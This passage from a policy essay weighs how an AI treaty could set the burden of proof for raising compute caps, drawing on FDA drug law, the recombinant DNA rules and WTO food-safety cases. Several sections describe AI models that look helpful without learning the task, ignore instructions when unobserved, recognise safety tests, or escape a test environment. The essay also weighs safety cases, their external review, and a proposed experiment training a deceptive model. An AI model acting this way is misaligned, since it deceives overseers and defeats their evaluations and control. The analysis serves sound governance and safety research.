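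The FDA had too few staff to examine thousands of products, so in 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences for help. By 1984, 22 years after the law passed, the FDA had reviewed 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. Some makers had no good evidence. One firm with products containing citrus bioflavonoid, a plant extract, submitted no controlled studies and argued that an exemption for older drugs covered them. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the firm. On the same day, in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), the court allowed the FDA to refuse a hearing to makers that could not point to any controlled studies. Without that power, the agency might have had to hold many hearings for makers that had no such studies.

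The makers formally bore the burden of persuasion throughout, but patients kept buying ineffective drugs for years because the default favoured the makers. Members of an AI treaty would face the same problem if they raised a compute cap and only later asked developers to justify the larger models already in use. In 1937 the FDA retrieved the remaining elixir by putting nearly all of its inspectors and chemists on the job, but nobody could retrieve a model that people had already downloaded.

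### The same words, a different standard

Congress did not specify in 1962 how many trials count as substantial evidence. The FDA took the term to mean two trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence, such as animal studies or results from similar drugs. Two of the agency's leaders made this the default in February 2026, in the medical journal article *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026).

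By convention, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. Suppose a useful drug has a 90% chance of passing. Out of 1,000 useless drugs and 1,000 useful ones, 25 useless and 900 useful drugs would pass a single trial. If the FDA required two trials, 810 useful drugs and fewer than one useless drug would pass both. The second trial therefore keeps out about 24 useless drugs, but also 90 useful ones. Good confirmatory evidence could also keep out some of those useless drugs, though how many depends on what the agency accepts.

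Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026) reported that former senior FDA officials were uneasy about how the agency had developed and announced the change. The consumer group Public Citizen complained that the article announcing the change predicted a surge in drug development without citing evidence. The agency issued draft guidance in June, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA issues revised draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2026) describes as broadening the use of single trials.

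The FDA made this change without a new law. As with the driftnet moratorium, a promise to lift restrictions is less reliable when the test for lifting them is loosely defined. An AI treaty that asked for "substantial evidence" would therefore also need to state how many tests are required and what counts as passing.

### What the burden costs

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known estimate of what the 1962 law cost in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to predict how many new drugs there would have been without the law. The actual number fell from about 40 a year to about 16, and he attributed nearly all of the fall to the law. He found little sign that people had wasted much money on ineffective new drugs before 1962, so the law's benefits looked small. He estimated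 that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

Later researchers mostly accepted that the law slowed innovation but disputed how much. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and many of the missing ones may have been minor variations on existing medicines. Output also fell abroad. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the causes of the British decline also affected the United States, the law might explain a further halving, which is still a large effect. Under a worldwide compute cap, economists would have no country outside the cap to compare with, which would make it much harder to estimate how much was lost by mistakenly keeping the cap.

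Some of the harm from drug regulation came from slow review rather than from the standard of proof. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had since given patients 140,000 to 310,000 more years of life, and that drugs later found to be unsafe had taken away at most 56,000. If an AI treaty's agency had too few reviewers, it would cause similar delays without making anyone safer.

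In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked what chance of approving a useless drug the standard should allow in order to minimise expected harm to patients. They weighed the side effects of useless drugs against the death and disability that rejected useful drugs would have prevented, using a Bayesian analysis that combines the probability that a drug works with the harm from each mistake. They took the harm each disease causes from American data, and set the size of the trial and the threshold for approval together.

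For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best error rate was about 24% to 28%, roughly ten times the conventional 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the convention. This is similar to setting a threshold from the ratio of L to B. But the lenient result for pancreatic cancer depends on a useless drug harming only the patients who take it, who have little to lose, whereas a dangerous AI system could harm people who never agreed to use it.

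### Makena and approval before proof

Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug before fully proving its benefit. The company must first show an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, then confirm the benefit later. The FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, on this basis in February 2011. In the main trial, which enrolled 463 women, 37% of those who received Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. The company still had to show that the babies were healthier.

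The confirmatory trial, of about 1,700 women, failed in 2019. Among those who received Makena, 11% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% in the placebo group, and the Makena group's babies were no healthier. The FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal that October. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023, four years after the first results of the confirmatory trial.

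The company argued that the second trial, which recruited most of its participants in Russia and Ukraine, had enrolled women at lower risk. The argument had some merit, but the trial recruited abroad partly because of the early approval. American doctors were already prescribing Makena, so few American women wanted to risk getting a placebo.

Congress tried to shorten such delays in December 2022. The FDA can now require that a confirmatory trial start before it grants accelerated approval, and companies must report their progress every six months. A company facing withdrawal can still meet officials and appeal in writing, but no longer gets a formal hearing. The default did not change, so a drug whose confirmatory trial has failed stays on sale until the agency acts. In the European Union, by contrast, a comparable conditional approval lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew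 it.

If treaty members raised a compute cap on provisional evidence, they would do better to copy the European rule than the American one. Under the American rule, a developer whose later tests went badly could keep training larger models while the members argued about what the results meant.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A phase 1 trial puts a few dozen volunteers at risk. An AI system can cause damage before its developer decides to release it, as OpenAI's escaped agents did in July 2026. Approval at release would come too late to prevent such damage, so the AI equivalent of permission to test a drug in people would be permission to train a system.

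*Certified Safe* proposes a process like drug approval for training runs above a large compute threshold. Before training, the company would submit details of the model, a timetable, an estimate of how its capabilities would grow, and proof that agreed safety and security measures were in place. During training, the regulator would list the requirements the model had to meet before release, and the company would plan experiments to test each one. The company would then run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results and set conditions for use. The first step is the weak point, because a forecast of a model's capabilities is a poor substitute for the animal tests that come before human drug trials.

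Drug trials also have a comparison group. Researchers can sometimes arrange one for AI, for instance by giving half of a group of novices access to a model and checking whether they get further with dangerous laboratory techniques than the other half. They cannot do this for the effects of superintelligence on the whole world, because there would be no second world without it to compare.

The outcomes in a drug trial are also fairly common. More than half of the placebo group in Makena's first trial gave birth early, so a few hundred women were enough to show a difference. Researchers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an AI catastrophe to be 95% confident that the chance of one was below 0.1%, the threshold in the earlier example. Companies therefore have to argue about AI risk from indirect evidence, often in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is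 safe enough in a stated use.

Finally, the FDA can seize a company's products if the company ignores a refusal, but the applicant under an AI treaty may be a state. If an international agency turned down Brazil, Brazil might have to accept the decision. The United States or China could ignore the decision or leave the treaty, and might have a seat on the council responsible for enforcement. Even a strict burden of proof in the treaty would therefore not bind all members equally.

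In other respects AI would be easier to regulate. *Certified Safe* points out that few companies can afford to train frontier models and that these companies develop them in similar stages. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, because the United States has only about five frontier laboratories, a government agency could test models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors.

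### Who wants approval before release

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of President Trump's National Economic Council, said that AI models that might create vulnerabilities should reach the public only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The executive order Trump signed in June was much weaker. It lets developers choose whether to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, and it does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. An earlier version allowed up to 90 days, but Trump worried that it would make American companies lose their lead, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking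 voluntary review of new models* (2026).

The government soon restricted two models anyway. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) reports that after Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut both models down. After weeks of private negotiation, Fable returned with new guardrails.

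In this small case, a government lifted a restriction on frontier AI, and nobody had set out in advance who had to prove what. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. He also opposes an FDA for AI because he expects companies to capture it and politicians to use it against their enemies. But he concedes that a formal approval system would at least provide public reasons and a way to appeal.

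Some in the industry want more regulation than the executive order provides. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes requiring independent tests of large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model that presented unacceptable risks. In the same essay, he complains that a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates fail. He thinks AI could make that assumption outdated. A state that wanted a higher compute cap could similarly argue that a presumption that large models are dangerous had become outdated.

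Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The July text of a rival bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk but requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". A model that might help someone build a weapon in two years could pose a material risk but not an imminent one. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the company's draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism, according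 to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Senate negotiators were already considering whether to let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In a September letter (ARI, 2026), a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate for binding government standards and for independent examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally.

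By early December, Congress had three main proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they place the burden of proof differently. The last column of this table follows from who would have to act before a release.

| Proposal | Check before release | If nobody can tell whether the model is safe |
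|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Depends on the standards |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations evaluate the model, and the government can block it | Release can probably go ahead |
| Anthropic's October draft | Registered evaluators assess the developer and its models, and the government can block an imminent risk | Release can go ahead |
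| June executive order | The developer may offer access for up to 30 days | Release can go ahead |

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, most closely resembles drug law. The SAFE AI Act divides the burden of proof between companies and the government. Its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide release. To use the act's emergency power, however, the government would have to identify a serious and immediate danger.

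The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but criticise the 18-month wait before most of it would apply. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, developers would need only about a fifth as much by the end of that wait.

The Institute for Security and Technology raises a different problem, which is that checks before release are only as strong as the capacity of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The centre would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model. If it fell behind, the default would determine who suffered. Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, developers would have to wait, as drug companies did before 1992. If release could go ahead unless the government objected,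 the public would get models that nobody had properly examined.

### One product or a whole activity

When the FDA approves a drug, every other unapproved drug remains illegal to sell. Raising a compute cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP is a much broader decision, because every developer in every member state could then train larger models, including developers whose safeguards nobody had checked.

Evidence about one model is therefore not enough. Suppose 20 developers each train a model under the higher cap, and each model has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 2%. The benefits would also grow with the number of developers, but probably less than twentyfold, since many of the models would do the same work.

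American drug law does have a way to approve a whole category. In 1972 the FDA began reviewing the ingredients of non-prescription medicines, such as antacids, group by group. Any company can now sell a product that meets the published conditions on ingredients, doses and labels without seeking separate approval. But the FDA reserved this route for ingredients that had already been widely used for years. If a compute cap had worked, models above it would have no such record of use.

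Members could keep the cap and exempt individual models. Each developer would have to show that its model was safe enough for a stated use, and the treaty's agency could withdraw an exemption without lowering the cap for everyone. The application process would favour rich companies, and those with exemptions might raise doubts about their competitors' models, as brand-name drug makers have done with cheaper generic drugs. But if a state later asked for a higher cap, reviewers would have results from models of the size it wanted to allow.

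## What evidence could show that development is safe

A burden of proof that nobody can meet amounts to a permanent ban. A drug company can meet its burden with a few thousand patients and several years of work. Whether an AI developer could meet its own depends on how large a step it wants to take and what evidence the treaty's members would accept.

### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies developing high-risk AI should have to present positive evidence that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds chosen by a regulator. This would reverse the usual rule for software, which companies can release unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. The paper named this requirement and discussed what would satisfy it. Prominent AI experts had already suggested something similar, and designers of American nuclear reactors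 must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

Its sample thresholds range from 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock to 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control over AI. The loss-of-control threshold is a hundred times stricter than the 0.1% threshold in the earlier example. These numbers are only illustrations, and a treaty would have to specify whether they apply to one model, one year or the whole industry.

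Regulators could examine a model's behavior, its internals and how its developer trained it. Behavior is the easiest to observe, but a model may only learn to look helpful. To test for this, a novice helps train a model at a task, and an expert then checks whether the model has learned the task or only learned to give answers the novice likes. A harder test uses the model's internals. An examiner gives the developer 100 models, an unknown number of which disregard instructions when they infer that nobody is paying attention. The developer has to identify these models even though their outputs are no different from the others'. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on model internals that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

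Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, also favour affirmative safety, but warn that risk estimates for new kinds of catastrophe may span a very broad range instead of giving a clear line. If reviewers could say only that the risk from a higher cap is between 0.01% and 5%, they could not tell whether it was below a 0.1% threshold, and the developer would fail to meet the burden of proof despite presenting a great deal of evidence.

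### Claim, argument, evidence and challenge

The usual format for positive evidence is the safety case, which British regulators first adopted formally for nuclear power in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope and objectives make up the claim. For the earlier request, the claim might be that a year of training models with up to 10^25 FLOP in inspected data centres carries less than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe.

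In a safety case, a developer presents evidence that its system is safe, such as test results, monitoring records and outside reports, and argues that this evidence is enough to support the claim. The developer can argue that its models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop them, or that they would not try. The first argument is the easiest to support today, but it fails as models improve. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe unless the arguments convince them, so a treaty that asks for a safety case places the burden of persuasion on the developer.

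A safety case is also limited in duration and scope. Buhl and colleagues sketch a sample case in which the developer must write a new one once additional training exceeds 10% of the original compute. Raising a cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP increases the allowed compute by 900%. By that standard, even an excellent safety case for a model at the old cap would not cover a model at the new one.

Reviewers need to challenge a safety case before it can count as more than a sales document. They look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or might not follow from the evidence. They can also build counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the system is not safe enough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods to challenge a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its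 model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it understood its situation and could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans. Its tests suggested that Gemini did not have both abilities.

The reviewers found that DeepMind's argument overestimated the abilities a model would need to be dangerous. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with no stealth involved. A model with access to the right system might need only one bad change that its overseers accept to do similar damage. The reviewers also judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument openly enough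 for them to criticize it. The review took a team of six about four person-months, a modest effort if the alternative is to accept a developer's word.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on safety engineering to point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of careful decisions throughout its development, not because planes don't crash in tests. AI developers tend to write their safety cases at the end of development, when all they can report is that they found no serious problem. This risks "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision the company has already made. To avoid this, a treaty would have to require the first version of a safety case before training begins.

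Numerical targets can also create false confidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case with a target of 1 in 10,000. The objections it lists as unresolved include that nobody has derived the target or assessed how confident anyone should be that the system meets it.

### What companies offered in 2026

OpenAI now accepts a version of the burden of proof. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

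OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November and covers research, internal use, and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had already announced that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run would wait while smaller runs produced more evidence of alignment. These are real concessions, but OpenAI chooses the standard, its own safety group can check the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them.

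In its 2025 policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the main risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured like a safety case. It argues from numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists its own limitations.

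METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed two parts of Anthropic's Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed this review, but it removed nothing. METR had much more private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought that they might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold. This second review would help the developer under a treaty that let members raise a cap when the risk was low, but would count against it if the treaty required proof that no model had crossed the threshold.

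Access has improved since. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and set out conditions for independence, such as holding no equity in the company. A foreign government would still need more. Tang's *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot currently confirm that the system a laboratory tested is the one it uses.

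Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of verification is premature, because companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She proposes that investigators generate evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that outside scientists can draw their own conclusions. This would suit a treaty, since delegates from rival states are unlikely to trust an evaluator's verdict if they cannot see the reasons for it.

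### How many trials it takes

If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident, reviewers rule out every value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

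| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

This looks much more demanding than the earlier calculation, in which four passes were enough. In that example, reviewers already knew how often dangerous systems pass the test. To learn that about real AI, they would need a set of systems they knew were dangerous.

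A computer can run three million short tests quickly, but tests that are variations on one question are far from independent. The acceptable failure rate also depends on how much the model is used. If a model performs a billion tasks a year, a failure rate of one in a million allows a thousand failures a year, and the members would have to know how many of those could be catastrophic.

The calculation also assumes that the trials come from the same process as the cases that matter. Three thousand clean trials of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP set a limit only for that model, not for one trained with ten times as much compute, which may be able to do things that the smaller one never attempted. Anthropic's report lists sudden change with scale among its limitations. Results from models of several sizes can reveal a trend, and correctly predicting the results for the next size is some evidence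 that the trend is real. A prediction for a model twice as large is more reliable than one for a model ten times as large, but neither provides much evidence about superintelligence.

This evidence is also weaker if models can recognise tests. If a model recognised 90% of its tests and behaved well in those because it recognised them, 3,000 clean trials would count as only 300, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Wasil and colleagues already cited signs that models recognise tests in 2024, and Anthropic concedes that this may be more common than it believes. Frontier models are becoming harder to oversee as they become more capable.

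### Consensus, proof and a clean record

The Statement on Superintelligence makes broad scientific consensus a basis for lifting its prohibition. Consensus can reflect evidence that no single test captures, and delegates can understand it without reading a thousand pages of results. But it is hard to decide whose agreement should count. Employees of AI companies know the systems best but profit from faster development. Outside scientists, as Cotra notes, have less to gain from speed, but they see much less of the evidence.

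How a decision rule treats dissent can matter even more than which experts are chosen. Suppose a restriction can be lifted only if the risk of doing so is below 0.1%, and that on a panel of 100 experts, 95 put the risk at 0.01% and five put it at 10%. The median estimate is 0.01%, well below the threshold, but the average is about 0.5%, five times the threshold. A rule that follows the majority would lift the restriction, a rule that uses the average would keep it, and a rule that requires unanimity would let any one of the five keep it in place. Counting votes without asking why the five disagree would be a mistake, because if they have noticed a flaw that the others missed, it doesn't matter how few they are.

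Experts may also agree because they have all read the same few papers. Barrett and colleagues checked a step in DeepMind's safety case that relied on "expert consensus". They found two sources behind it, which supported only a weaker claim than DeepMind's.

A mathematical guarantee would avoid these arguments, since rivals can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Researchers can already prove, for some models, that a small change to the input will not change the output. Wasil and colleagues found few formal guarantees for frontier systems, and described two steps to producing one, which are finding a statement that would be good evidence of safety if it were true and then proving it. AI has made proving much easier. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, according to 日本時事新聞. Finding the right statement is still hard,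 because nobody knows how to express "this model will not help to cause a catastrophe" in mathematics. Proofs about narrower matters, such as whether a chip can exceed a set limit, are more realistic and could support one part of a safety case.

A record without incidents is the easiest evidence to understand, but it is weak when the feared event is rare. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke apart in 1986. By the calculation above, that record was compatible with a failure rate of nearly 12% per flight. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, whom Wasil and colleagues quote, warned afterwards that a danger that had not yet caused a catastrophe might cause one next time unless people understood it completely.

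The record may also be incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for incidents missed one from January, which it found only in August. A treaty that rewarded a clean record would give developers a reason to search less carefully. A better treaty would reward them for finding and explaining near misses.

### How biologists relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA

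Scientists have met a burden of this kind before. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some feared that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone the experiments that worried them most.

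The voluntary moratorium lasted until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the researchers it funded. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria. The levels were based largely on guesses, since nobody had measured the danger.

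Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH set out to measure it with a worst-case experiment. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in newborn rodents. With their colleagues, they put the virus's complete DNA into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, both by mouth and by injection. Mice produce antibodies after even a slight polyoma infection, so the researchers had a sensitive test for infection. They worked in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a former centre for biological weapons research.

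In results published in 1979, mice that received live bacteria carrying the viral DNA in a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, did not become infected. The viral DNA did infect mice when the researchers cut it out of the plasmid and injected it. This showed that the first result was not due to defective viral DNA.

One less reassuring finding was that injections could infect mice when the researchers joined two copies of the viral DNA end to end and carried them in a virus that attacks bacteria, though far less effectively than polyoma itself. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon asked in *Nature* that year whether the experiments had assessed all the risks. Their question was fair, because the researchers had tested a worst case for only one route to harm, infection by one virus. This provided little evidence about other routes, such as bacteria that produced a hormone or a toxin in the gut.

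In January 1980 the NIH allowed most experiments with the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, to go ahead at the lowest level of containment, and it loosened the rules further over the next two years. The polyoma results were only part of the reason. Earlier relaxations had taken effect in January 1979, before the results were published. They drew on expert meetings, including one at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, whose chairman reported agreement that K-12 could not become an epidemic pathogen. Some participants objected that his summary neglected the possibility of genes passing from K-12 to hardier wild strains. The historian Susan Wright has argued that scientists' lobbying and commercial competition did much to drive the relaxations. Nearly half a century later, the epidemics that people feared have not occurred, so the decision looks right, even if the evidence at the time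 was thinner than its supporters suggested.

### What an AI equivalent would need

In a comparable experiment for a request to raise a cap to 10^25 FLOP, researchers might train one model of that size to deceive its overseers. They would then run it in a sealed facility with a realistic copy of a company's network and see whether the planned safeguards stopped it from causing harm. If the safeguards worked, members would have some reason to expect them to work against models that nobody had trained to deceive. The treaty would need an exemption for the experiment, just as the NIH guidelines allowed polyoma research at P4.

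Containment would be harder. Biologists had long experience of keeping microbes inside sealed laboratories, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026. The researchers would also need an equivalent of the injected viral DNA, to confirm that the model could do harm with the safeguards off. Otherwise a good result might mean only that the model was incompetent, or that it recognised the experiment and held back, which bacteria cannot do.

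Choosing the worst case would be the hardest part. Rowe and Martin could pick a virus that they knew was highly infectious in the animal they tested. AI researchers have no ranking of dangers to choose from, and a model they train to deceive may do it less skilfully than one that learns to deceive by itself. Several teams could each build the most dangerous model they could think of, with critics of relaxing the restrictions choosing some of the designs. The result would also need an expiry date because training methods keep improving.

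Evidence of this kind could plausibly justify a modest increase in a cap, but not an end to a ban on superintelligence, because researchers would have to build a superintelligence to test the worst case.

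## When those who keep a restriction must justify it again

When safety is this hard to prove, a treaty can help those who want to relax a cap by making its supporters defend it periodically. A sunset clause does this by ending the cap on a set date unless members renew it. A review clause only requires members to re-examine the cap, which stays in force unless they change it.

A deadlock among the members ends the cap under a sunset clause but preserves it under a review clause, even if the evidence and debate are the same. Finke's five-year term is a sunset clause, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty has a review clause, with conferences every three years.

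The food-safety rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) fall in between. They set no expiry date for restrictions, but a government that keeps one because the evidence is unclear must continue looking for better evidence. If it stops, its trading partners can take it to a tribunal.

### Food safety and the duty to keep looking

The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, in force since 1995, lets each member choose how much protection it wants, even if that is more than international standards recommend. But members must base their rules, both old and new, on an assessment of the risk, and may not maintain them without sufficient scientific evidence.

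The United States and Canada used the agreement to challenge a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. A WTO panel first held that the government imposing such a rule bears the burden of proof. The WTO Appellate Body reversed this in January 1998, ruling that the complaining country must make a prima facie case that the rule breaks the agreement before the other side has to answer. The panel had reasoned that because the agreement presumes a rule is lawful if it follows international standards, a stricter rule must be presumed unlawful, which the Appellate Body called a non sequitur.

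A complainant can get help with that first step by asking for the reasons behind a foreign rule that might restrict its exports and does not follow an international standard. The other government has to give them. The Appellate Body pointed out that the answer may give the complainant what it needs to bring a case. A state that wanted a higher compute cap would benefit from a similar right, since it may otherwise have to guess why other states oppose the change.

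Europe lost the hormones case anyway. Some of the studies it relied on showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but did not look at the small residues left in meat. An AI treaty with a similar test would not let members defend a cap of 10^24 FLOP merely by citing the dangers of superintelligence.

Europe also argued that the precautionary principle had become a general rule of international law. The Appellate Body declined to decide whether it had, and held that precaution did not override the duty to base a rule on a risk assessment. But it allowed governments to rely on a minority of scientists if they were qualified and respected, and required only that the evidence reasonably support the rule. In the earlier example of 100 experts, a government could rely on the five who put the risk at 10% if they had sound reasons.

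Precaution does have a place in Article 5.7 of the agreement, which allows a provisional rule when there is some evidence of a risk but not enough to assess it properly. A government that uses this article has to meet four conditions:

- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The government bases the rule on the information that is available.
- It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
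- It reviews the rule within a reasonable period of time.

The first two conditions apply when a government adopts the rule, and the other two apply for as long as the rule remains in place. A government that fails to meet any one of the four loses the case.

Japan lost a WTO case in this way in 1999. It kept out American apples, cherries and other produce that might carry a pest called the codling moth, but would admit a variety once exporters had shown that fumigation worked on it. Every new variety of apple needed its own tests, even if the same treatment had worked on all the earlier ones. Japan argued that the testing rule was at least valid provisionally. The WTO Appellate Body found that the information Japan had collected did not address the central question of whether differences between varieties affect how well fumigation works. It also agreed with the panel that Japan had waited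 too long to review the rule. The duty to review was then only about four years old, but the missing information would have been fairly easy to collect. What counts as a reasonable period for review depends on how hard the information is to get, so members of an AI treaty would presumably have longer because theirs would be harder to collect.

The United States did not win on its proposed alternative, which was to test each product once and apply the results to every variety. An expert advising the panel thought that neither side's position had scientific support, and that extending the existing results to all varieties was something like intuition. The panel therefore was not convinced that the American alternative would protect Japan well enough, and that finding stood. The lack of scientific evidence weakened both Japan's defense of its rule and the American case for a milder one. A state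 that wanted to replace a compute cap with inspections could likewise succeed in challenging the cap but fail to show that inspections would protect well enough.

The hormones dispute returned after Europe passed a new law in 2003 that banned one hormone permanently and five others provisionally. Europe justified the provisional bans on the ground that scientists did not know enough to assess those five. The United States and Canada kept the tariffs they had imposed in retaliation for the old ban, and Europe complained about the tariffs. A panel rejected the provisional ban because international experts had already assessed these hormones. The panel thought only a "critical mass" of new evidence could make that knowledge insufficient.

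In 2008 the WTO Appellate Body rejected a stricter standard for restricting a product provisionally. It held that a government needs only new evidence, from a qualified source, that casts doubt on whether scientists can still assess the risk objectively. In that case, which concerned hormone-treated beef, one possible example of such evidence came from a test a hundred times as sensitive as older ones. The test found less natural oestrogen in young children than scientists had assumed, so the extra amount from treated beef might matter more. By the same logic, if researchers discovered that models had been recognising their safety tests, members of an AI agreement who had raised a compute cap based on those tests could lower it provisionally.

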